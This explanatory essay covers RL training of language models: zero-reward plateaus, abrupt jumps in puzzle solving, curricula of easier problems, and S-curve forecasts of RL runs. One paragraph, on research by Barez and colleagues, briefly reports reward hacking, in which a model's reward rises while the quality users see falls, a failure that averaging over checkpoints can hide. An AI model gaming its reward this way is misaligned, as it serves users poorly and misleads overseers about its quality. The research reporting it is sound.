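A model learns nothing from a batch without any reward. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so if every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and so is the gradient.

Learning is slow even after rewards start to arrive. Take the simplest possible model, with a single weight $\theta$ and success probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Gradient ascent on the expected reward gives $d\theta/dt=p(1-p)$, and therefore

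$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2$$

Starting from $p=0.001$, the model takes about 1,000 time units to reach a success rate of 10%, then only 27 more to reach 90%. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 10% after about 95 units. The length of the plateau is roughly inversely proportional to the initial success rate. In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, by contrast, the plateau grew only logarithmically as the starting value shrank. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, but with 16 attempts per problem this speeds up learning at most about fourfold.

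A better base model starts with a higher $p$ and may have no visible plateau. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, all of which must be right. A small model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem in 0.5% of attempts, and a larger one with 95% accuracy per step solves it in 7.7%. By the equation above, the small model's plateau is about 15 times as long, so small models are a poor guide to when a larger model will jump. But developers can estimate $p$ for the large model before RL begins by sampling its answers, unless success is too rare to observe.

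### From no correct answers to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a plateau and jump of this kind in a real language model. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots, and invented a programming syntax for the solutions so that models could not have seen them before. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

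RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Giving partial credit for each test case a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but then learning stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers therefore used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. They report the same pattern in other model families, model sizes and types of problem.

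Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but a grokking network fits its training examples before it generalises, and their model was still failing at its training task during the plateau. All-or-nothing scoring can make the learning itself sudden here, because the score is the reward. In the dispute over emergent abilities, that kind of score was used only to measure models, so it could only make gradual learning look sudden.

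It is harder to tell whether the model gained a new ability. If all the puzzles were equally difficult, 12,800 failures would be compatible with a success probability of up to about 1 in 4,300. At that rate, roughly one batch in six would contain a success. The failure of plain RL suggests that the true probability was much lower, but a puzzle that went unsolved in 128 attempts was not necessarily impossible for the model.

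### How easier problems shorten the wait

Adding easier problems can get training past the zero-reward stage. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Several methods designed to help, including denser rewards and incentives for varied answers, failed. When the training set included easier examples, the model eventually learned to solve the hard task with the same RL algorithm. Partial credit did help in Sun and colleagues' experiments, so its value evidently depends on the task and on how the reward is designed.

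*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains theoretically why the mix of problems affects how abruptly a model learns. It analyses a one-layer transformer that already knows how to do each step of a task and has to learn to combine the steps. For problems with more than a certain number of steps, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Rewards still rise steadily if the data include problems of gradually increasing length, because progress on each length makes the next one learnable. Large gaps between lengths lead to long plateaus and sudden jumps.

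A simplified example shows why. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 90% of 10-step problems, 37% of 100-step problems and 0.004% of 1,000-step problems. If it trains only on 10-step and 1,000-step problems, it has little left to learn from the short ones and almost never gets a reward on the long ones. Adding 100-step problems would keep improving its accuracy per step until it solved the 1,000-step problems often enough to learn from them.

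Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Models trained on a full range of lengths improved steadily, while those trained on widely spaced lengths improved in delayed jumps or hit plateaus that never ended. The same model can therefore learn abruptly or smoothly depending on its training data. A frontier developer with a broad mixture of problems might see few jumps, except on tasks much harder than anything else in the mixture.

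### Forecasting a whole RL run

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, showed that the average result of RL can be quite predictable. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. Half of the possible gain is reached at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. The model was tested every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out maths problems, with 16 attempts at each.

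For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate as the run continued to 100,000. The curve put the pass rate's ceiling at 0.645. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours was still accurate at 45,000. Across three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the estimated ceiling varied by less than 0.02.

This S-curve is not evidence of a sudden transition. With the fitted steepness of 1.70, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute. Individual problems could still go from unsolved to solved abruptly without this being visible in the average over 1,000 problems. If 20 problems went from never solved to always solved, the pass rate would rise by only 0.02. The researchers also usually fitted the curve without the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rose fastest,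 although including them barely changed the fit for the 8-billion-parameter run.

Each forecast also only extends a single run by a factor of two or three, with the same model and data. Khatri and colleagues leave prediction across model sizes to future work. Even at one model size, short runs could mislead without a fitted curve, because some methods that did better at first had a lower ceiling. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the reliability of such extrapolations depended on the training mixture and the type of task.

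*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports even smoother behaviour inside the model. Weights and outputs changed roughly in a straight line during RL, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the line explains) above 0.7. That threshold does not rule out jumps, because a quantity that stays at 0 for the first half of a run and at 1 for the second has an $R^2$ of 0.75. Stronger evidence that the runs were smooth is that the researchers could obtain later models by extrapolating from earlier steps.

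RL also seems to change relatively few weights. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) cites research which found that RL often changes only 5 to 20% of a model's weights, fewer than fine-tuning on examples does. This fits the idea of a small correction, but the number of changed weights does not determine how much or how suddenly behaviour changes.

### Changes between checkpoints and changes in the finished model

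A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes RL training in two stages. Models first learn individual skills quickly while their answers get shorter, then slowly learn to link those skills into plans while their answers get longer. The survey places the "aha moment", a sudden gain in reasoning and reflection, in the second stage. Huang and colleagues connect the aha moment that DeepSeek described in R1-Zero with the plateaus and jumps in their theory. However, a striking answer from one checkpoint would be weak evidence of a transition, because the behaviour might have been getting more common for some time.

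Barez and colleagues describe research on changes between successive checkpoints in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are expected to prefer. The researchers distinguish reward hacking, where the reward rises but the quality users would see falls, from collapse, where both fall. Averaging over checkpoints can hide these failures.

Cheng and colleagues tracked performance during training to fit their curves, but they compared the models' strategies and the range of problems solved only before and after 200 steps of RL. Those comparisons can't show whether anything changed suddenly, though they are relevant to whether RL creates new abilities. On a task called BoxNet, maths training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate per attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. If every problem had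 started with a 3.8% chance of success, the original model would have solved practically all of them in 1,024 attempts. Most must have started with a far lower chance, so an average success rate is a poor guide to which problems a model can learn to solve through RL.

More often, especially in maths, RL raised success per attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a set of 240 questions, the trained Qwen model also used fewer strategies, averaging 2.66 per question compared with the original model's 3.24. Even so, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been rare rather than new, since a strategy that the original model used 4% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about half the time. To find out whether the shift was abrupt, researchers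 would have to classify strategies at checkpoints throughout training and sample enough answers to detect the rare ones at the start.
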